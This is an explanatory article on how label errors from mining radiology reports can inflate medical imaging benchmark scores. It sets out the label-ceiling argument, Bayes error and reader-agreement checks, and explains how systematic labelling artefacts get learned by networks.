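# When very high accuracy on medical imaging benchmarks reflects labelling artefacts rather than disease, and how to test for it

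## What a medical imaging benchmark measures

A medical imaging benchmark is a collection of medical images, such as X-rays or scans, each stored with a label such as "pneumonia present". Researchers run a model on the images and count how often its output matches the labels. The score therefore measures agreement with the labels. How well it also measures the model's ability to detect disease, which is how most people read it, depends on where the labels came from.

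### One X-ray, from the clinic to the test set

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, print the report of one patient at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patient had a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma and now had a fever, so the hospital took frontal and side chest X-rays to look for pneumonia. X-ray machines sometimes write text into the picture, such as the patient's position and the time. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) point out in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a Large Publicly Available Database of Labeled Chest Radiographs* that nobody can recover the original picture afterwards.

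A radiologist then wrote the report. It describes well-aerated lungs, an implanted catheter port, and bulky contours in the middle of the chest that fit the known lymphoma. The summary at the end, which radiologists call the impression, reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid or pus.)

The X-ray later went into MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of 377,110 chest images. Labelling that many by hand would take years, so Johnson and colleagues used two programs to derive the labels from the reports. One was the CheXpert labeller, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues had built for a similar dataset from Stanford Hospital (*CheXpert*, 2019). It searches the impression for phrases from a list that radiologists drew up, then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as negative, uncertain or positive. A mention that matches no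 rule counts as positive. The labeller then merges the mentions into one answer per finding. For the patient with lymphoma the answer was "pneumonia", the opposite of what the radiologist had written, probably because the negation rules missed the wording. The labeller missed other denials too, recognising about 71% of the 83 denials of pneumonia in 687 reports that a radiologist checked by hand for Johnson and colleagues.

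The last step is to split the data into training, validation and test sets. Developers fit the model's parameters on the training set, compare versions of the model on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final score. Johnson and colleagues drew 500 patients at random for validation, reserved the 293 patients with at least one hand-checked report for testing, and used the other 64,586 for training. They split by patient because having X-rays of the same person in more than one set would be a form of data leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model during development. A test set that shares its source and labelling method with the training data is called an internal test set, and most published scores come from one.

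### Where labels come from

The reference standard is the procedure for establishing whether a disease is present. Many researchers used to call its result "ground truth". *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* says that CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, dropped that phrase in its 2024 update, and that researchers using the checklist are now asked to report how far the people reading the images disagree.

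Text mining of radiology reports is the cheapest source of labels. A mined label records a program's interpretation of what a radiologist wrote, and radiologists leave things out. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, note that a follow-up report may omit a finding the ward already knows about, which adds a false negative to the dataset. Pneumonia is also difficult to label because doctors diagnose it from symptoms and laboratory tests as well as the image. Irvin and colleagues included it only to mark images that suggested infection. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) distinguishes "silver" labels, which people derive from reports, from "gold" labels, which they derive from the scans themselves.

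A label from a single reader records what one person saw on one occasion. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) review AI for finding inflammation around the roots of teeth. They cite a comparison in which two specialists read the same 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth.

Having a panel of readers vote or agree on each label reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but different panels can still reach different answers, and the choice of panel can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from a deliberately fallible classifier. Measured against the public labels, the advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.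 A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of them indeterminate. Measured against the new labels for the remaining 27, the accuracy of the same decisions rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain too small to be statistically significant on that many images. It isn't clear that the new labels are better, because the three readers agreed only slightly before they conferred, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

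Biopsy and follow-up add information that is not in the image. Half of the 186 cancer-imaging studies in *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* used a definitive standard of this kind, mostly examination of tissue under a microscope. Where biopsy is uncommon, as with tumours inside the eye, follow-up can replace it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Risk Stratification of Choroidal Melanoma* describes one study that counted a lesion as transformed if it grew by more than half a millimetre within 24 months. But people have to interpret biopsies too. In *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning* (2019), three expert pathologists failed to reach consensus on 11% of the test biopsies in the first round and on 5% after a second.

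Doctors also don't biopsy every patient. For one set of breast ultrasound tasks, *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* used the laboratory result as the label where there was one, mostly for suspicious lesions, and the opinion of two physicians otherwise. So labels within one dataset can rest on quite different evidence.

Alkhattab and Bokhary suggest judging a reference standard on three easily confused properties. Independence means that whoever assigned the label did not use the image being tested. Accuracy is how closely the labelling procedure tracks its target. Construct validity is whether that target is the disease named in the claim. For example, a blinded CT reading of a tooth is independent of the ordinary dental X-ray but still misses about a tenth of the lesions that microscopy confirms.

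### Accuracy and the other scores

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 20 of them (2%) have pneumonia. This is close to the 2.4% of CheXpert training studies labelled positive for pneumonia. A model sorts the patients as follows.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Model negative | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model sorts correctly: (18 + 882) / 1,000, or 90%.
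- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom it marks positive: 18 / 20, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it marks negative: 882 / 980, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients marked positive who have the disease: 18 / 116, or about 16%.

A program that calls every patient healthy would be 98% accurate, eight points better than the model, but would detect no cases of the disease. This happens because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of patients with and without the disease. Here only 2% of patients have the disease, so sensitivity gets a weight of 0.02.

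PPV depends on prevalence as well. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives the formula:

$$PPV = \frac{Sensitivity \cdot Prevalence}{Sensitivity \cdot Prevalence + (1 - Specificity)(1 - Prevalence)}$$

If 500 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the same model would have a PPV of 90%. Disease is often far more common in benchmarks than in the clinic, so a benchmark PPV can be much too high for clinical use. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. Entries were scored at a realistic ratio of 100 healthy images to each cancerous one. Several separated cancerous images from healthy ones well, but most had a low PPV. At that ratio, a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity still produces more false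 alarms than correct detections.

Most models output a number for each patient, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. The 20 sick and 980 healthy patients form 19,600 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the sick patient gets the higher number, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The program that calls everyone healthy ties every pair, so it gets 0.5. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reported an AUROC of 0.89 for a model that detects prostate cancer on MRI, so the model ranked the patient with cancer higher in about 89 pairs out of 100. That figure came from external validation, which tests a model on cases from hospitals or datasets that supplied no training data. AUROC does not change with prevalence, so it can't show how many false alarms a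 clinic would face.

The columns of the table above show each patient's true state, but in a benchmark they would show each patient's label. The patient with lymphoma would be in the left-hand column, labelled as having pneumonia, and a model that correctly found no pneumonia would be marked wrong.

### Three things called overfitting

People tend to use the word "overfitting" for three different faults that can make a model score well in development and badly on patients.

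In the textbook sense, overfitting means memorisation. A large network can memorise the label of each training case, including wrong labels, without learning anything that helps with new cases. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of memorisation in neural networks, shows the typical sign, which is that validation error rises after a certain point in training as the network memorises its training labels. Test sets exist to expose memorisation directly by measuring performance on cases the model was not trained on.

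Developers can also overfit to the test set by trying many versions of a model, checking each against the same test cases and reporting the best score. Part of that score is luck with those particular cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this as a well-known way that a held-out set stops being independent of the model.

Choosing a model's settings on the test data may inflate scores less than textbooks suggest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five non-medical benchmarks and compared picking the best of 30 settings on validation data with picking it on the test data. Picking on the test data inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of network and benchmark the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the networks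 hardly changed. Medical competitions can draw many more than 30 attempts, and among eight that Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined, one on collapsed lungs showed overfitting larger than the winner's lead over the top tenth of entries. A fresh test set reveals this overfitting too. Jaspers and colleagues allowed each team one submission a day during development and only one on the final test data.

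The most important fault for medical benchmarks occurs when a model learns a regularity that is present in both the training and test sets but not in the clinic. Testing on new cases from the same source does not reveal this fault. The regularity may be a shortcut feature, which is a cue in the image that correlates with the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease. It may also be a labelling artefact, which is a pattern in the labels that comes from how they were made.

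*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape.

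An internal test set cannot show whether a model detects disease or a labelling artefact, because developers make it by shuffling a pool of cases and setting some aside. Any association between a cue and the label in the pool therefore appears in both the training and test sets, apart from chance variation. If one rule detects pneumonia and another detects a mark on the film, and each matches the label in 95% of the pool, both will score about 95% in training and in testing. A larger test set only makes these estimates more precise. Separating the rules requires cases where the mark appears without the disease or the disease without the mark, or labels from a different procedure.

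A model's score can fall sharply when it is tested on a different dataset. Rafferty and Rajan trained a standard network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and got an average AUROC of 0.921 on held-out images from the same collection. On CheXpert, the same network scored 0.516, barely above chance. The drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause, since the two collections differ in patients, equipment and labelling.

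### What an expert-level score leaves open

In 2017 the developers of CheXNet, a neural network, claimed radiologist-level detection of pneumonia, and researchers have since often presented their results as comparisons with doctors. In a fairly careful comparison, Irvin and colleagues took 500 chest X-ray studies, used the majority vote of five radiologists as the label, and compared their model with three other radiologists. The model did better than all three on enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, but worse than all three on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

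So for some findings, in patients from one hospital, the model matched a panel's opinion more closely than individual radiologists did. That is a real achievement, but the comparison had limits. Neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or earlier scans, which doctors normally use. Three of the five panel members had also labelled the validation set that Irvin and colleagues used to choose their final model, which may have slightly favoured the model. And all eight radiologists worked from the same images as the model, so a disease that doesn't show on them counts as absent.

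Alkhattab and Bokhary put this last point in symbols. Let D be the disease, H a human reading of the picture and M the model's output. A study with labels from the same picture reports P(M = 1 | H = 1), the chance that the model agrees with a positive human reading. Its title usually promises P(M = 1 | D = 1), the chance that the model finds the disease. The two can be far apart. Of the 44 dental studies in their review, 33 took their labels from the pictures that the model had received. For dental X-rays there happens to be a check against tissue, and a single digital view showed only 27% of confirmed lesions. Suppose a model reports 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity against human readers, and responds to the disease only through what those readers would see. Its sensitivity to the disease itself would be

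$$0.90 \times 0.27 + 0.02 \times 0.73 \approx 0.26$$

Real models don't have to behave that way, and one that picks up signs readers miss would do better. Still, one commercial family of dental systems had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% against blinded CT, though the two studies also differed in size and patients. This matters when the claim is about disease, but not when the claim is only that the model finds what a reader would call a dark patch on the film.

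A score at or above expert level shows only that a model predicts one source's labels very well, not whether those labels follow the disease, which image features the model relied on, or whether the test cases were new to it. A low score would at least prompt someone to investigate these questions, but people usually stop looking after a high one, even though an extremely high score may itself be a reason for suspicion.

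## The argument that a score can be too good for its labels

Suppose that 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong. A model that detected the disease perfectly would disagree with every wrong label and score 90%. If a real model scores 97% on the same test, detecting the disease cannot explain the whole score. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A share *e* of the test labels is wrong.
2. The errors leave no trace in the image. A model that receives only the image then has no way to predict them, so even a perfect detector agrees with the labels only 1 − *e* of the time.
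3. The model agrees with the labels more often than 1 − *e*, by more than sampling error.
4. Therefore the model has another source of information about the labels, or someone has misjudged *e*.

The label ceiling, 1 − *e*, is the highest agreement with imperfect labels that a perfect detector of the disease could reach.

The "other source of information" could be something visible in the image that predicts labelling errors. A slip in data entry probably leaves no such clue, but a systematic error often does. For example, if a labelling program tends to misread the reports of patients who have a catheter port, a model can learn to predict the program's mistakes from the port, which is visible on the X-ray. The model may also have been trained on the test images and their wrong labels. The argument doesn't establish which of these explanations applies.

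### How many errors the model must repeat

If 100 of 1,000 test images have wrong labels and a model agrees with 970 of the 1,000 labels, the model must repeat at least 70 of the 100 label errors, because at most 30 of them can be among its disagreements. Its accuracy against the truth depends on where those 30 disagreements fall.

| Where the 30 disagreements fall | Label errors repeated | Further errors by the model | Accuracy against the truth |
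|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong labels | 70 | 0 | 93% |
| All on correct labels | 100 | 30 | 87% |

Any other arrangement gives a figure in between. So the 97% score overstates the model's accuracy by at least four points, and the model may be less accurate than the labels, which are right 90% of the time.

In general, if the model disagrees with a share *d* of the labels, and *d* is smaller than *e*, it repeats at least 1 − *d*/*e* of the label errors. Its true error rate lies between |*e* − *d*| and *e* + *d* by the triangle inequality, where the distance between two lists of answers is the share of cases on which they differ. These bounds hold whether or not the model's errors are independent of the labeller's, because they cover every possible arrangement of the disagreements.

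The same bound also gives the range of measured error for a known true error. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, considered an email filter with a true error rate of 0.5% and test labels with an error rate of 6%. The measured error would be between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how often the filter and the labels are wrong about the same messages. A filter with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured error between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter could have the lower measured error. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, also derived upper and lower bounds for a classifier and a labeller whose errors may be related.

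If the errors really are independent, the bounds shrink to a single expected value. A model with true error rate *t* agrees with the labels when both are right or, for yes-or-no labels, when both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)(1-t) + e\,t$$

With *e* at 10%, this is 0.9 − 0.8*t*. It can't exceed 90%, and a model that classifies 97% of patients correctly should score only 87.6%.

Sampling error matters because the 10% is usually an estimated error rate for the labelling process, not a count of wrong labels in the test set. A test set of 1,000 images would contain about 100 wrong labels, with a standard deviation of roughly 9, so it could not plausibly contain only 30 by chance. A test set of 100 images would contain three or fewer wrong labels about 0.8% of the time, which is unlikely but possible.

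### The ceiling for AUROC

Many imaging papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. The matching formula comes from Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Let *a* be the share of wrong labels among images labelled positive, and *b* the share among images labelled negative. If the errors are unrelated to the image once the patient's true state is fixed, then

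$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Suppose we draw one image labelled positive and one labelled negative at random. With probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) both labels are right, and the model ranks the pair correctly with probability equal to its true AUROC. If exactly one label is wrong, the two patients have the same true state, and the ranking matches the labels half the time. If both are wrong, which has probability *ab*, a backwards ranking counts as correct. Adding up the cases gives the formula. A perfect detector has a true AUROC of 1, so its measured AUROC is 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2.

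When the disease is rare, the AUROC ceiling can be well below the accuracy ceiling. For example, if 100 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a labelling procedure might find 90 of those and wrongly mark 18 of the 900 healthy patients. Only 28 labels are wrong, so the ceiling for accuracy is 97.2%. But 18 of the 108 positive labels are wrong (*a* = 16.7%), as are 10 of the 892 negative ones (*b* = 1.1%), which puts the AUROC ceiling at about 0.91. A model with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.87 on these labels. A reported AUROC of 0.95 would therefore need explaining, even though 97% of the labels are correct.

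Because the formula is linear, this kind of noise shrinks the differences between models without changing their expected order. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that the same holds for accuracy when every label has the same chance of being flipped. A leaderboard with randomly wrong labels can therefore rank the entries correctly while understating every entry's accuracy, although chance can more easily reverse the order when the gaps are smaller.

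### Bayes error

The label ceiling assumes that a model predicts the labels by detecting the disease. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier, including one that uses the catheter port or text in the corner of the film, could reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. So a model that has learned a labelling artefact can exceed the label ceiling, but it can't be expected to do better than the Bayes error allows on fresh cases. If it does, the cause must be luck, leakage or repeated use of the test set rather than anything in the image. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the Bayes error partly as a check for overfitting to the test set.

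Their estimator is simple. Suppose that, for images exactly like this one, the label would be positive 80% of the time. The best guess is "positive", and it fails 20% of the time. Ishida and colleagues call the 80% a soft label, *c*. The unavoidable error on one image is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *c*, and the estimate for the whole set of *n* images is the average:

$$\text{estimated Bayes error} = \frac{\min(c_1, 1-c_1) + \min(c_2, 1-c_2) + \dots + \min(c_n, 1-c_n)}{n}$$

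For example, if five radiologists split 5–0, 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on four images, the terms are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the estimated Bayes error is 15%. The calculation needs neither a trained model nor the images, so a hospital could supply its doctors' stated confidence and keep the scans private. If the soft labels were exact, an estimate from 500 images would have a 95% probability of being within about three percentage points of the true value.

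In practice the soft labels come from a handful of votes, which makes the estimate of unavoidable error too low on average. Consider an image on which radiologists in general are evenly divided, so that the unavoidable error is 50%. The closest five radiologists can get to an even split is 3–2, which contributes 40%, and by chance they will sometimes split 4–1 or 5–0, which contribute less. The average contribution is 31%. With a single reader it would be zero, and the estimated ceiling on accuracy would be 100%. With too few readers, the estimated ceiling is therefore too high, and suspicious scores can go unnoticed.

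Ishida and colleagues proved that this bias disappears as the number of votes per image grows, but their bound on its size was very loose. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tightened it in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*. They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs of animals and vehicles, for which another team had collected about 50 votes per test image. The new bound lowered the largest possible bias there from 0.557 to 0.00276. The improvement depends on having many votes and on most images being clear-cut. For a panel of five readers, which is typical in medical imaging, the simplest general form of the new bound, √(π/(2*m*)) with *m* votes per image, still allows a bias of 0.56. This is too loose to be informative, because a Bayes error can't exceed 0.5.

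The estimated Bayes error can also be too high. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, it came out above the 0.05% test error of a Vision Transformer, a standard image network, which should be impossible. Ushio and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the votes used for the estimate. The benchmark's creators gathered the photographs by searching for class names and then shrank them, whereas the later voters saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure. The votes therefore reflected uncertainty about a harder task than the one that produced the labels. A medical equivalent would be to take labels from radiologists who had the full scan and the patient's history, and then estimate the accuracy ceiling from readers who had only a compressed copy of one image.

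To correct for this, Ushio and colleagues use isotonic calibration. They sort the images by soft label, from lowest to highest, fit a non-decreasing curve to the benchmark's own labels, and replace the original soft labels with the curve's values. This works if the voters put the images in the right order, even if their percentages are wrong. Percentages that are only right on average aren't enough. If a fifth of the patients are ill, giving everyone a soft label of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated in that sense but yields a Bayes error of 20%, even when every image clearly shows whether the patient is ill. The assumption about order is doubtful for labels that a program mined from reports, because the program's mistakes depend on the wording of the report, and a reader looking at the images has no reason to be unsure about the same ones.

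*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the method to the best possible AUROC. To test an estimator when the true value is unknown, they replace a known share of the labels with random ones and check whether the estimate changes as expected. If the random labels have the same proportion of positives as the originals, the formula for the new optimum reduces to the one from Menon and colleagues.

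### Agreement between readers

Most medical datasets don't have enough votes for any of this, so researchers often compare a model's score with how well human readers agree. Kofler, Wahle and colleagues (2023) offer a theory for this comparison in *Approaching Peak Ground Truth*. They define peak ground truth as the point beyond which closer similarity to the reference annotations stops improving performance in real use. To locate it, they measure how well different readers agree with each other and how well one reader's first and second readings agree. They expect the peak to lie between these two levels, and take a score above one reader's self-agreement as a sign that the model has begun to fit the annotation noise. They wrote mainly about segmentation, which is outlining a structure in an image.

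For yes-or-no labels, the bracket can give the wrong upper limit on accuracy. Suppose each reader misreads a random 10% of images, independently at each reading. Two readings agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of images, whether they come from two people or from the same person twice. A perfect detector agrees with any one reading on 90% of images, eight points above the supposed limit, without fitting any noise. If a reader instead makes the same mistakes every time, self-agreement is 100%, but a perfect detector still matches only 90% of the labels. Reader agreement is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace an estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

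Agreement also varies a lot from image to image. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 500 CheXpert test studies, which had been read by five reference radiologists and three comparison radiologists. They grouped the cases by how the five reference radiologists had voted on each of 12 findings. Where all five agreed, the comparison radiologists matched the label with an average accuracy of 0.95. Where the five split 3–2, average accuracy was 0.63, not much better than the 0.5 expected from a coin flip.

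Their model of this is a biased coin. If a share *p* of experts would choose the majority answer on each case, another expert has an expected accuracy of *p*. With *p* = 0.6, that expert has a 98% chance of getting at least 50 cases out of 100 "right" but only about a 0.002% chance of reaching 80. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of reaching 80 is 99%. For a mixed test set, the expected accuracy is the average over its groups of cases:

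$$E(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{\sum_k n_k\, p_k}{N}$$

where group *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *N* cases and agreement *p<sub>k</sub>*. So a score of 99% can be quite innocent. If experts are unanimous on 98% of the cases and split 60–40 on the rest, the expected accuracy is 99.2%. The same score would be astonishing on a set made up of difficult cases, so an agreement figure from one dataset can't serve as the ceiling for another.

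Expected human accuracy isn't a ceiling for a model either. If 60% of all radiologists would see a finding on an image, a panel of five will have a majority for it about 68% of the time. On such images, a model that always gave the profession's majority view would therefore match the panel's label about 68% of the time without any labelling artefact, while a single radiologist would match it about 54% of the time.

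Elangovan and colleagues were more worried about the opposite error, in which uncertain labels hide a model's weakness. They measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. On enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 overall and Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.66, which looks like parity. But on the cases where all five reference radiologists agreed, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 lower than the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement, which also helps when a score is suspiciously high. A good detector should be highly accurate on the unanimous cases. Very high accuracy on the 3–2 cases means that the model can predict which way a nearly even vote went, and it is hard to see how it could do that from signs of the disease alone.

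They also analysed about 200,000 German mammography screenings. Where two doctors disagreed and a third decided, a simulated human reader had an accuracy of 0.67. This result is weaker than it looks, because the simulation drew one of the existing opinions at random, and an opinion drawn at random from a 2–1 vote matches the majority two-thirds of the time by definition.

### Models that are better than their training labels

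A model trained on labels with 10% errors can be wrong less than 10% of the time if the errors are random. Suppose many similar images show pneumonia and 30% of them have the wrong label. A network that can't tell which images are wrongly labelled matches the most labels by calling all of them pneumonia, which is correct. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives general conditions under which the best prediction of the noisy label and the best prediction of the true label are the same for every input. Under those conditions, a classifier trained on noisy labels can approach the best possible accuracy on clean ones, given enough data.

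Some experimental evidence for this comes from chest X-rays. Gündel and Maier (2019), in *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise*, trained a network to detect tuberculosis on a collection of 800 images, randomly flipping some of the training labels but none of the test labels. The AUROC was 0.924 with no labels flipped and 0.809 with 30% flipped. Used as a yes-or-no test for tuberculosis, the partly flipped labels would have had an AUROC of 0.70, so the network was already more accurate than the labels it had learned from. Gündel and Maier then flipped a new random quarter of the labels on each pass through the training data, which raised the AUROC to 0.918. They suggest that this helps because it temporarily corrects some wrong labels.

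However, the test set had only about 160 images, and the results were erratic. With the added flipping, the network did better when 30% of the training labels were wrong than when 10% were. Gündel and Maier also chose the best version of each network using clean validation labels, which a developer with only noisy labels would not have.

Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell's *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) describes a similar experiment on children's X-rays, with 1,000 training images and simulated readers who mislabelled between 5% and 25% of them. An ordinary network had AUROCs of 0.65–0.79 against the original labels. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to two altered copies of the same image raised the range to 0.75–0.84. Hibi and colleagues conclude that the improved network beat the individual readers in most cases. These results seem to support that conclusion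 only at the higher error rates, since a reader with 5% random errors would have an AUROC of about 0.95.

The clearest example comes from spam filtering. Cormack and Kołcz report that the best filters make fewer errors than the users whose labels they learn from. People who sorted one large email collection for a research project mislabelled 6.7% of the messages.

Poor training labels therefore do not prove that a model is poor. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes the related point that random noise in the test labels raises the measured error without necessarily lowering actual performance. A model that learned from labels with 10% random errors and is now right about 99% of patients would score about 89% on a test set with the same error rate. When the noise is random, a very good model scores just under the 90% ceiling, so a score well above that ceiling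 is odd.

### Objections

The weakest part of the argument is usually the estimate of *e*, because whoever rechecks the labels also makes mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's verdict is just another expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided differently. If 5% of labels are wrong and an auditor independently errs on 5% of cases, the auditor will dispute 9.5% of the labels, and the estimated ceiling will be 4.5 percentage points too low.

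The triangle inequality shows how often the auditor can be wrong before the conclusion fails. Suppose the auditor disputes 10% of the labels and the model disagrees with 3%. If the auditor is wrong on up to 4% of cases, the true label error rate is between 6% and 14%, and the model still repeats at least half of the label errors. If the auditor could be wrong on 7%, the true rate could be as low as 3%, and a score of 97% would need no special explanation. A small audit adds sampling uncertainty, since finding 20 wrong labels in a random sample of 200 is compatible with an error rate from about 6.6% to 15%.

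Rechecking only the labels that the model disagreed with is a common shortcut, but it makes the estimate worse. In the example of 1,000 images, auditors would recheck 30 labels and find at most 30 errors. They would put *e* at 3% or less and the ceiling at 97% or more, so the model's score of 97% would not exceed the ceiling. They would miss the 70 or more errors that the model repeated, because the model agrees with those labels. An audit also has to include a random sample of the labels that the model agreed with.

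The assumption that labelling errors are unrelated to what the image shows is also rarely quite true, because labellers tend to miss faint disease. If 10% of the patients have pneumonia too faint for the labellers to notice, and the model misses it too, the model and the labels can agree perfectly while both are wrong about those patients. The model is still less accurate than its score suggests, but it has learned to miss the same cases as the labellers rather than to rely on a shortcut such as a catheter port or text on the film, and this calls for different remedies.

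The biased-coin model of Elangovan and colleagues assumes that the correct answer is whatever most experts would say, so it doesn't fit labels that come from biopsy or follow-up. With those labels, disagreement between radiologists doesn't limit an imaging model's accuracy. Radiologists might agree on 75% of scans while a model matches the biopsy on 90%, because the scan contains signs that people don't notice. The model's accuracy is still limited by how often the biopsy is wrong and how much the image shows about the tissue.

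High agreement between readers shows that a high score is possible, but not that the score reflects correct diagnoses, because readers can also agree when they share a mistake. If all five members of a panel were trained to overlook the same subtle sign, their votes are unanimous, the soft labels are all 0 or 1, and the estimated Bayes error is zero. Kofler and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors push both of their limits too high. Hibi and colleagues consider a bias shared by every reader almost impossible to correct in training, because the model will learn it and be "accurate but biased". Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes experiments by Holodnak and colleagues in which methods that assume independent labellers estimated accuracy less reliably as the labellers became more alike.

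For the same reason, a score below the ceiling doesn't show that a model has avoided learning the label errors. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the model scores 88%. Its 120 disagreements per 1,000 images might include all 100 wrong labels, in which case it gives the correct diagnosis for 98% of patients. Or they might all fall on correct labels, in which case it has repeated every label error and gives the correct diagnosis for only 78%. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that high accuracy on a supposedly independent test set may mean only that a method has fitted the systematic noise very well. A model could do that without reaching the ceiling. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking the model's output on images whose labels are wrong.

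## Label errors that a network can learn

A network can only memorise random label errors one by one, which doesn't help it with new images, but it can learn a systematic error as a general rule. If a labelling program confuses two conditions that share a name, and the second condition is visible on the X-ray, the network can learn to make the same mistake on new patients.

Random errors do limited harm in training because most similar images still have the right label. But if most images in a recognisable group have the wrong label, the network learns the wrong answer for that group. AUROC is even more sensitive because it depends only on ranking. Suppose a program wrongly gives a pneumonia label to 30% of healthy patients with a catheter port and 5% of those without one. A network raises its AUROC by ranking healthy patients with ports above those without, even though most healthy patients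 with ports have correct labels.

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared random label errors with errors that depend on the image, using 107,180 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They corrupted the training labels at a rate of 50% and left the test labels clean. An ordinary network still reached 93.8% accuracy when the wrong labels were chosen at random. It reached only 76.6% when they were taken from another network's guesses, so that each named a tissue the image resembled. At a rate of 20%, the gap was about one percentage point.

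These are the highest accuracies at any point in training, and Ma and colleagues needed clean test labels to find them. By the end of training, the network had fitted many label errors of both kinds, and its accuracy was below 60%. If the same process had corrupted the test labels, many of the errors the network learned from look-alike tissues would have counted as correct answers.

### How report mining creates patterns

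The patient with lymphoma got a pneumonia label because a program missed the report's denial of pneumonia. Radiologists tend to deny pneumonia when another doctor has asked about it, so missed denials probably affect mostly patients who have a fever or are in intensive care, whose X-rays look different from those of healthy outpatients. Some denials don't contain the word "no". *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a report that mentions the removal of a tracheal tube, and so names a device that is no longer there.

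Hedged wording causes a different problem. A report that says "cannot exclude pneumonia" is neither positive nor negative, but many training methods require one or the other. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, trained networks of the same design on CheXpert with labels from different programs, then tested them against radiologists' readings of the 500 test studies. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and central chest, the network trained on the original program's labels had an AUROC of 0.69 when hedged mentions counted as negative. When they counted as positive, the AUROC was 0.30, which means the network usually scored patients with the finding lower than patients without it. It had presumably learned something about which patients radiologists hedge over, who were not the patients with the widest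 outlines. With labels from a newer program, the AUROC was 0.85.

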